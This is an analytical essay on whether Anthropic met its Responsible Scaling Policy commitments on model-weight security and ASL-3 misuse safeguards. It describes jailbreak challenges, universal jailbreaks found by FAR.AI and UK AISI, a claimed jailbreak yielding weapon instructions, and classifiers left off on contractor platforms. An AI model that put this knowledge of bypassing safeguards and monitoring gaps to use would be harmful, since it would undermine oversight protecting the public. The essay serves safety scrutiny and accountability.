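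This does not address the scenario, although it sounds like a denial. A standard can apply in full at a host's data centre and still not cover threats from the host's own people, if it excludes such insiders everywhere. Habryka therefore asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. He wrote that a yes would mean Anthropic was in compliance, but that he would remain sceptical if he had only Clinton's word for it.

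According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly by email that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the post's concerns, and added some comments off the record. Clinton had first denied making any exception for cloud deployments, and then relied on a rule that leaves certain people out of the standard. The two positions are compatible, but a reader who saw only the comment under the post would probably have thought Anthropic claimed to be secure against its hosts.

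Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who later led development of version 3 of the policy, publicly took the second position. He wrote that the scenario was out of scope and that the May change made this clear. He treated Clinton's point about the level of security at cloud partners as a separate issue. He also doubted that the scenario was realistic. He did not think the hosts had teams dedicated to stealing from partners with executive approval, or that executives were likely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

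### Who counts as an insider

Version 2.2 does not define "insider", and its footnote only distinguishes basic insiders from sophisticated ones. Anthropic attached that footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and in its changelog it justified the exclusion by the small number of *employees* who might be capable of theft. Both details support Habryka's view that insiders are Anthropic's staff or at most its contractors. He also pointed out that, under the wider reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executive of any competing company, with a request not to use them, and still comply with its policy because the recipient would be an insider.

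Karnofsky had searched for "insider risk" and found a page on defining insider threats by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. He thought CISA's definition supported something closer to his own reading, that what matters is authorised access, not who employs the person. He argued that people with permission to enter are hard to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work, and that a company has its own motives to limit their number and vet them. However, a general definition cannot settle what a particular policy means, especially one that introduces insiders as a kind of employee, although grouping people by access is sensible for a security team.

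Another participant in the thread looked at how RAND, a research organisation, used the word "insider" in its report on securing model weights, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance. RAND gives company employees as an example of an insider threat, so the term could include others, but it mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses such threats.

Habryka had also put the question to between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and to the language models Claude and Gemini. He reported that nobody outside Anthropic, human or model, had found Karnofsky's reading natural. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. This evidence is informal because he chose the people and wrote the prompts. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, though he was not confident either.

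Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's version of the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Neither figure comes from Anthropic, and the smaller one may be too low if Greenblatt was right that the exclusion could cover a large share of Anthropic's own technical staff. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He thought the exclusion would cover fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

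They were counting different people. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* model weights, which a data-centre technician may have without being authorised to access the weights. Karnofsky meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He wrote that, even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | Whom the exclusion covers at a host | Number of people excluded |
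|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access (Habryka's reading) | Nobody | 50 to 100 (Habryka's estimate) |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process weights (the footnote's wording, if hosts' staff can be insiders) | Technicians, administrators and executives who can reach the machines | 2,000 to 3,000 (Habryka's estimate) |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's reading) | Only those with permission | No estimate; Karnofsky expected most to be at Anthropic |

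Karnofsky's reading excludes fewer people from Anthropic's claim, but it also brings back Habryka's original complaint. If a technician who can reach the machines but is not allowed to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, then the claim holds only if Anthropic is highly protected against that technician. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic had that protection. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought such protection unlikely. Neither man claimed to know how hard the theft would be, and Clinton, who was better placed to know, had said he could not discuss partnerships.

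It is also unclear how Karnofsky could call the whole scenario out of scope if most of the people carrying it out were in scope. The two statements are consistent if someone in the plot has authorised access. Habryka guessed that Anthropic might be counting the hosts' top executives as having authorised access. He found this very strange because it seemed to give the heads of rival AI developers permission to study Claude's design. Karnofsky did not confirm the guess, but said Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the standard did not require protection against the thief.

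### How likely and how harmful would such a theft be?

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that one of Google, Amazon or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of such work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. He thought the resulting scandal would be roughly as big as Volkswagen's over diesel emissions, which was enormous but still happened. These are personal guesses, but if the 6% annual chance stayed constant, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be about 27%.

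Anthropic's commitment is about how well the weights are protected when someone tries to steal them, so a low chance of an attempt would not show that Anthropic was meeting it. Habryka suspected that Anthropic was relying partly on deterrence because it believed that a host that stole the weights would very likely be discovered. A company that sells access to Claude has a lot to lose if it is caught, but deterrence works only if someone would notice the theft, and the host controls much of the evidence.

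Karnofsky's better argument was about harm. At the current level of AI ability, he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. A cloud company that copied Claude to learn a rival's methods would be unlikely to build a biological weapon with it. This is plausible, although it does not address what happens if the copy then leaks. Keeping out most opportunistic attackers is also a lower standard than the one Anthropic had declared. In May 2025 Anthropic had summarised ASL-2, the level it said it was moving up from, as protection against opportunistic theft.

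Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was particularly reckless, and was not even sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. A reply in the thread gave two reasons it might not be. Companies might hesitate to spend $100 billion on training a model that competitors could steal, which would slow the race between them, and outsiders who obtained the weights could check whether a secretive developer had built something dangerous. Neither reason bears on whether Anthropic complied with its RSP. Habryka wrote that he cared less about the security commitments themselves than about "the RSP meaning anything at all".

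He suggested that Anthropic write an exception for major hosts into the policy. Failing that, it could use a different word from "insider", or at least define the word. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He had also come to think that the level of detail in the policy was probably a mistake, because it was hard to know in advance which measures would reduce risk the most.

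### What version 3 did to the commitment

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, drops the list of attackers and the insider footnote instead of clarifying them. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls".

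Under version 2.2, a critic could pick an attacker from the list and ask whether Anthropic was highly protected against it, as Habryka did. Version 3 instead commits the company to staying at least as secure as it was. If a host's staff could have copied the weights in 2025 and still can, Anthropic has kept that commitment. An outsider who never knew how strong the controls were will also find it hard to tell whether they have weakened.

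Alongside its own plans, Anthropic published measures that it recommends for the whole industry. For the same class of models, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights", which is close to what Karnofsky had said was enough. It recommends much stricter measures for models that could automate AI research, but adds that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This implies that a capable rival outside such a regime is a threat, and Google is both a host and a rival. Karnofsky had allowed for this when he wrote that theft by a host could add appreciably to the risk once AI was more capable.

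The rewrite changed more for these later models than for current ones. Version 2.2 had reserved ASL-4 for such models without spelling it out, but GovAI equated the security part of ASL-4 with RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. SL4 appears only in version 3's recommendations to industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally and unconditionally. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. For models that could automate AI research, it plans ambitious security research projects and also central records of all critical development work. AI systems would search these records for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by insiders.

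A stricter duty applies in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model of that kind, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it can too. Anthropic revised the policy four more times up to July 2026 but did not change its wording on ASL-3 protections and SL4. According to Anthropic's policy page, by April 2026 it had started the security research projects and set more detailed goals for them.

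In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost but that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the top of the scale, is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for not promising SL4, the level that Anthropic turned into a recommendation. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, though its insider change of May 2025 had arguably already made compliance slightly easier in this way.

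GovAI read the new version as weakening Anthropic's commitments on future security but keeping its existing protections. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong safeguards but could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it commits to weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. GovAI still preferred this to keeping the old promise and relying on its escape clause, because Anthropic would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

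GovAI's assessment that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections applies to the measures in place, not to the commitment behind them. That commitment became looser because Anthropic no longer names the attackers it must be able to stop, and the dispute over hosts was entirely about which attackers the commitment covered.

Habryka and the policy's defenders agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically aggressive, and after the rewrite he thought the company was right to abandon them. He also thought it should answer for breaking a promise, since employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding. GovAI acknowledged that some people had lost trust for this reason, and that Anthropic had not corrected the impression that its promise to pause was binding. Both accounts imply that the earlier security commitments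 were poor evidence of what Anthropic would do once those commitments became burdensome.

### Unauthorised use through a vendor

Two months after the rewrite, a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through a partner. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they got in on the day Anthropic announced it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing, and that they had used it regularly since. Anthropic had restricted the model because it considered it powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The source also said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity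 purposes.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* described the environment as a contractor's and reported that the users had found the model by guessing its web address. Anthropic had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems.

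The reports describe people using Mythos, not taking its weights, although the headline of the *Fortune* article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, could suggest that a copy of the model had escaped. The incident would therefore not breach a standard on weight theft, and it is not evidence that a cloud host could copy Claude. It does lend some support to Habryka's starting point, that a developer's security depends on its partners' security. He had imagined a corporate espionage team with an executive behind it, but if the reports are right, a few people in a chat group got past a restriction that Anthropic considered important by guessing an address.

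## Was Anthropic's evidence for its misuse safeguards sufficient?

Unauthorised use like that of Mythos Preview falls under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic published more test results for this standard than for security. By May 2025, it had good evidence that its safeguards made a model much harder to misuse. But it had not shown that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, as a criterion in its own policy requires.

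### From weeks of guidance to a universal jailbreak

Anthropic makes its case in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document. The case starts with the novice described in the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic expected that this person would need weeks or months to make a weapon and would have to ask a model dozens of questions.

Claude's ordinary safety training makes it refuse these questions, so the attacker needs a jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next would not help much, and neither would one that introduces errors into the answers, since a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Anthropic concluded that the attacker needs a "highly effective universal jailbreak", which works across the whole subject and leaves most of the model's ability intact. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong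 and colleagues, 2025) had presented the same reasoning four months earlier, when it introduced the kind of classifier guard that Anthropic later deployed.

The last step in Anthropic's argument was that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, and that it could detect and patch the ones that did appear. It expected a publicly known jailbreak to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", so an attacker who needed help for months could not rely on the model.

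That estimate depends on how often a jailbreak becomes public and how long Anthropic takes to block it. Anthropic wrote that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. If a typical fix takes five days, one new public jailbreak every 50 days would leave the model vulnerable a tenth of the time. If a fix takes a month, one every 300 days would have the same effect. Anthropic did not estimate how often new public jailbreaks would appear.

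A tenth of the time might also be enough for an attacker who saves up questions, because a person can ask dozens of them in an afternoon. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on attackers needing new advice as their work proceeds. Someone whose experiment fails in the sixth week, for example, could not have asked about that failure in the first. This need for repeated advice is plausible for laboratory work but less so for planning.

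Anthropic considered other routes, such as buying a secret jailbreak or abusing an exemption for trusted users, and called them unlikely. It also called it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak alone, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists looking for one. But a bounty hunter may find a different flaw and leave the attacker's open. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic partly answered this objection by noting that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may close several. In the same report, it changed its assessment of an attacker finding a universal jailbreak alone from unlikely to "plausible".

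### How Anthropic read its own standard

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that there were several reasonable ways to interpret this and chose a "largely qualitative" one. It would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way of such misuse. It set no numerical target because there are no real-world statistics to base one on.

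Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of the policy, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring its safeguards to be 100% effective against the threats it had identified. It argued that the policy does not clearly demand either, and that the policy's rules on monitoring and rapid repair make sense only if some attacks will succeed. The policy also describes risk management as "proportional" and "iterative", and Anthropic thought the downsides of extremely restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits.

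These are good reasons not to demand perfection, but a significant obstacle can fall far short of it. The policy's red-teaming criterion, "highly unlikely," is a standard between the two. A good lock is a significant obstacle, but a burglar with a month to spare may still be quite likely to get through it.

Anthropic's focus also fits poorly with the word "persistent". It gave most weight to attackers who use a publicly known jailbreak, meaning one that a person could find with an internet search. It explained that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that it had promised to end that situation. Doing so probably stops most people who would try, but someone who gives up after failing to find a ready-made jailbreak is not very persistent.

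Anthropic could have kept its qualitative reading and still said in advance what would count as failure. The forecast of public jailbreaks on one day in five to ten comes close to doing this. But Anthropic promised only to "consider" burdensome remedies if jailbreaks proved far more common, and it described its possible responses as examples, not commitments.

### The public challenge

Anthropic's main evidence came from people who attacked earlier versions of the safeguards. In the first test, it invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

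In February 2025 Anthropic opened another version to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four eventually did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

The 339 excludes everyone who failed at the first question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same main title as the research paper, gives the full number of users as 13,960. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, calls the 339 simply "participants" in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. By using the smaller number, Anthropic chose the comparison less flattering to itself, since four out of 339 is about 1.2% and four out of 13,960 is about 0.03%.

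Anthropic made the challenge easier than real misuse in two ways. An automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also didn't repair the safeguards during the week as attacks came in. But the one-week limit made the challenge harder. Nobody finished in the first five days, and all four winners finished on the sixth or seventh. More people would presumably have succeeded in a longer test, and Anthropic's threat model assumes attackers have weeks or months.

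The average of 50 hours is hard to interpret for the same reason. It probably understates the typical effort, because it includes only people who succeeded within a week and leaves out skilled people who would have needed 150 hours. But the fastest attacker matters more than the typical one, because he can publish his method for others to use. Fifty hours is also only about a tenth of a three-month full-time project. That is a real obstacle but hardly a prohibitive one for someone with the winners' skills, which the novice in Anthropic's threat model may not have.

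Anthropic judged that only one of the four winners used a universal jailbreak, and it called another winner's borderline. According to HackerOne, the other two used several different jailbreaks to get detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic left out this distinction in its Safeguards Report and presented all four results as evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find.

The omission matters because an attacker needs the answers, whether or not a single method produces them all. Two people answered the whole set without the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic argues an attacker needs. Their success took a lot of work, though. Even the winners who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Without a grader, the same work would probably have taken much longer.

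Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, had objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks on the day the public challenge opened. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. In its May announcement, Anthropic said its ASL-3 measures are not intended to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. The disagreement is about how much help an attacker needs. A partial jailbreak gives him little if he needs dozens of answers, but it could give him most of what he needs if two or three would get him past the hardest steps.

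### How much a jailbreak weakens the answers

Anthropic also argued that a successful jailbreak usually makes the model less useful. It measured this with a rubric, a scoring sheet listing the details that an unguarded model often includes when it answers a question. An answer earned points for the details it contained, and participants in the public challenge had to reach a pass mark on each question. The Anthropic results were:

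| Question | Pass mark | Average score of an unguarded model | Average score of jailbroken answers that passed | Jailbroken score as a share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 8.25 | 6.2 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 69% |
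| Total | 35 | 55.95 | 38.7 | 69% |

The jailbroken answers' total score was about 69% of the unguarded answers' total. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher", but the jailbroken answers scored higher on question 2.

The 69% is a poor measure of how much the jailbreaks weakened the model. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they would usually score just above the pass mark whether or not the jailbreak had done so. Anthropic acknowledged that stopping early probably explains much of the gap between the jailbroken and unguarded scores. The pass marks alone add up to 63% of the unguarded total, and the jailbroken answers exceed them by only 3.7 points, 2 of which come from question 6.

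The comparison also has a smaller bias in the other direction. The jailbroken averages include only answers that passed, but Anthropic does not describe any such filter for the unguarded ones. This may explain the result on question 2, where the unguarded average is only slightly above the pass mark and some unguarded answers probably fell below it. A fairer test would run each successful jailbreak many times on the same questions and average all the answers, including the failures.

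Anthropic's trial with 24 people is better evidence. The participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and they had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would impair the model as much.

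The trial also raises a doubt about the first step of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had left short interactions out of its main analysis because it thought attackers would benefit far more from sustained advice, though it admitted that it could not be confident of this. Yet in its own trial, a few days with an unguarded model clearly improved people's plans. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that in a similar two-day trial, plans written with an unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for plans written with the internet alone. All of the participants still made critical errors, and having a plan is far from having a weapon, but the result suggests that someone who got past the safeguards for two days would gain something.

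Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that safety cases for frontier models should not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's abilities. Their conclusion came a year after the release of Opus 4 and concerns newer models, so it does not prove that Anthropic was wrong about the jailbreaks of May 2025. But it means that the argument for later models has to rest on how rare jailbreaks are and how fast Anthropic fixes them. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

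### The guards Anthropic tested and the guards it released

Neither of the two large tests used the classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed this and explained why it mattered. The released classifiers were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to get past. Also, the public challenge was about chemical weapons, but the released classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, and the difficulty of jailbreaking a model varies by question.

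Anthropic tried to fill the gap with automated tests. It applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and the new guards blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting examples. It also replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty programme. The new guards blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack. These results make it less likely that the new, smaller guards were much weaker than the prototype, but a fixed set of old attacks cannot show how well the guards would withstand someone who studies them and adapts.

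Testers attacked versions of the guards that were candidates for release and found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information, though most of it was badly degraded. Anthropic said it had found effective remedies, but it did not publish how many testers took part, how long they spent or how often they succeeded. These tests were the most relevant to the released system, but outsiders know less about them than about the public challenge.

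The evidence on repairs was more specific. Anthropic took earlier attacks, had language models write variations on them, and retrained a classifier on the results. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one or two hours to test, though putting it into service could take days. Anthropic acknowledged that some future attacks would probably need entirely new defences, which it expected to take weeks or months.

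Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. He judged that Anthropic had decent evidence that its safeguards were pretty robust, but not a full, valid safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). The argument was weakest in moving from the tests to the released safeguards, and from a jailbreak being hard to find to an attacker being unlikely to succeed.

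### What Anthropic reported after the release

By February 2026 Anthropic had nine more months of experience, and its forecast had held up well for public jailbreaks. It reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since launch. Its threat-intelligence contractors had not found any in private forums either, though Anthropic noted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. On average, more than 100 people a month had been trying to break the guards for a bounty, and the top reward had risen from $26,000 to $45,000.

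Anthropic's record on repairing jailbreaks was worse. Bounty hunters and outside testers had found some that "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and Anthropic was still working on the latest one. It did not say how long the repairs had taken. Slow repairs do little harm while such jailbreaks stay private and rare, but if one became public, they would quickly increase the share of days on which the model is vulnerable. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks in past conversations, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. In May 2025 it had counted this monitoring among its layers of defence. Without it, Anthropic is less likely to notice an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret.

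Anthropic had since improved its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) reported that red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours attacking a newer system without getting it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model. The UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI also attacked various versions. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had in 2025, but it uses the same measure of failure that Willison had questioned.

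A more basic problem came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's latest risk report, reported that the guards had not run at all on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the guards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging that would have alerted reviewers to the traffic.

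Anthropic went back through the transcripts with a Claude model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason depends on the assumption that short conversations provide little help.

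The contractors did not need a jailbreak, so none of the red-team results applied to them. The Deployment Standard has a separate criterion for trusted users with looser safeguards, which requires other controls that give equivalent assurance. That criterion would apply even if, as Anthropic might argue, the red-teaming criterion covers only "generally accessible systems". Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, so the vetting seems unlikely to have met the criterion.

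Anthropic changed its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that other gaps of this kind were now more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) also thought the correction suggested further errors, and pointed out that Anthropic does not strictly define what separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". He added that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

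## What do outside jailbreaks prove about such a claim?

Most outside jailbreaks prove only that a developer's safeguards are imperfect, which the developer has usually already admitted. A jailbreak counts against the claim that the safeguards were sufficient if it works across many requests, leaves the model about as capable as before, gives an attacker significant help that other sources don't, and keeps working after the developer tries to fix it. Nobody has publicly shown that a jailbreak of Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 met all four conditions. The lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because people who find jailbreaks can rarely publish the proof.

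### What a jailbreak has to show

Developers and testers disagree about how many requests a "universal" jailbreak must cover. In May 2025 Anthropic was worried about jailbreaks that work on most questions in a domain. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a higher bar by requiring a single prompt that gets answers to all ten of its questions about biological and chemical risks. The rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for this, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI was therefore willing to pay for success with several prompts, which Anthropic had left out of its main argument. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for attacks that work across "a range of malicious requests", with no fixed share. So a researcher can announce a universal jailbreak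 in good faith and find that the developer doesn't count it as one.

Even a perfect jailbreak gives an attacker no more than the model could provide without safeguards, so its value depends on what the model can do. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the ASL-3 threshold for the two-day planning trial is a score 2.8 times that of people who had only the internet. People using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group. The margin of error on their score alone would allow a ratio from about 2 to 3, so the trial cannot show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, because it saves such expensive tests for weaker models that might still qualify for ASL-2.

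UK AISI has stronger evidence that AI models help non-experts. It found that non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. For example, if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, slightly more than half of the AI group would have. A feasible protocol is only one step towards a weapon, but a jailbreak of a recent model probably gives real help if the model's answers stay accurate.

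A jailbreak that fails one of these conditions does not show that the safeguards work. Anthropic's policy requires the company to argue that they do, so a critic can also successfully challenge the claim by finding a gap in that argument.

### FAR.AI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, attacked Opus 4 shortly after its release. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* that FAR.AI had found at least one simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. He asked how Anthropic would stop Claude from explaining a more dangerous, multi-step process if the company could not stop Claude from giving the formula for sarin.

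A commenter under his post pointed out that FAR.AI had targeted a chemical weapon, while Anthropic had said in its announcement that its new measures initially covered only biological ones. This weakened the finding considerably. The commenter referred to "our strongest ASL-3 protections", so he presumably worked at Anthropic. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had added this limit after the jailbreaks appeared, but the earliest archived copies he could find already included it. FAR.AI's team later acknowledged that it had missed the footnote with the limit and said it had not meant to mislead anyone.

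This defence supports the guards better than it supports Anthropic's determination that its safeguards met the standard. The test did not run against the guards, so it is not evidence of how well they prevent biological misuse. But Anthropic's threshold also covers chemical weapons. Anthropic justified limiting the guards to biology by saying that biological weapons account for the vast majority of the risk. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can dismiss the jailbreak. If the threshold is read literally, though, the jailbreak gives some reason to doubt that the safeguards met the standard for everything the threshold covers.

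FAR.AI's team later got past the biology guards too. It estimated this took around 40 person-hours and said the method was general enough to extract information in a range of settings. The team reported the vulnerability, and Anthropic patched it. Of the public cases, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it was within the scope of the guards and apparently worked across many requests. FAR.AI has not shown publicly how accurate the answers were or how much they would have helped a novice, and neither side has said how long the patch took.

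The effort is also close to the average of about 50 hours that Anthropic reported for the winners of its own public challenge. FAR.AI's result therefore supports Anthropic's published estimate of the difficulty more than it undermines it.

In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported "critical vulnerabilities" in both Opus 4 and GPT-5. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, so its framework required strong safeguards before release. FAR.AI found these safeguards stronger than those on OpenAI's earlier model o3, but still managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards". It said OpenAI mitigated the problem before releasing the model. FAR.AI promised more information after a disclosure period, but does not appear to have published a fuller account.

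If the repair worked, the public never had access to a version of GPT-5 with this flaw, so the jailbreak is not evidence against the safeguards OpenAI released. It does show that a model can refuse every prompt on a fixed list and still be jailbroken by someone who keeps changing the prompts. This limits how much reassurance readers can take from OpenAI's system card, which reports that the protected model refused every prompt in the longer tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

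### A second set of testers for GPT-5

UK AISI also attacked the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. More detail about these tests is public, although most of it comes from OpenAI. According to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute tested the safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, met OpenAI's staff about once a week, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some reports with engineering changes and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also closed gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

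The testers had help that a real attacker would lack. They could use prototypes and a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and read OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this help, so a count of a dozen reports overstates how exposed the product was to ordinary attackers.

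OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing.

Hours of effort are an incomplete measure because forty hours in private is very different from forty hours during which each failed attempt may alert the developer. But the ban system was off during the tests, so the tests do not show how well it works. OpenAI did not say how many flags lead to a ban, or how it would deal with an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts.

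### The claim about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, an AI security company in Seoul, announced that it had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, in 30 minutes. AIM said the model gave detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox, and also mentioned anthrax elsewhere in the announcement. The text, published by CIO Influence as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, is unclear about whether the attack took 30 minutes or succeeded within 30 minutes of the model's release.

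The smallpox claim would be serious if it were true, because the guards are supposed to block exactly this kind of content. But AIM's announcement contains little that an outsider could check:

- **Many requests:** AIM called the weakness "near-universal" and said it worked on several sensitive topics, but gave no number of questions or success rate.
- **Ability:** AIM described the answers as actionable and step-by-step, but named no biologist who had checked them.
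- **Real help:** It made no comparison with what a person could learn from the internet or a textbook.
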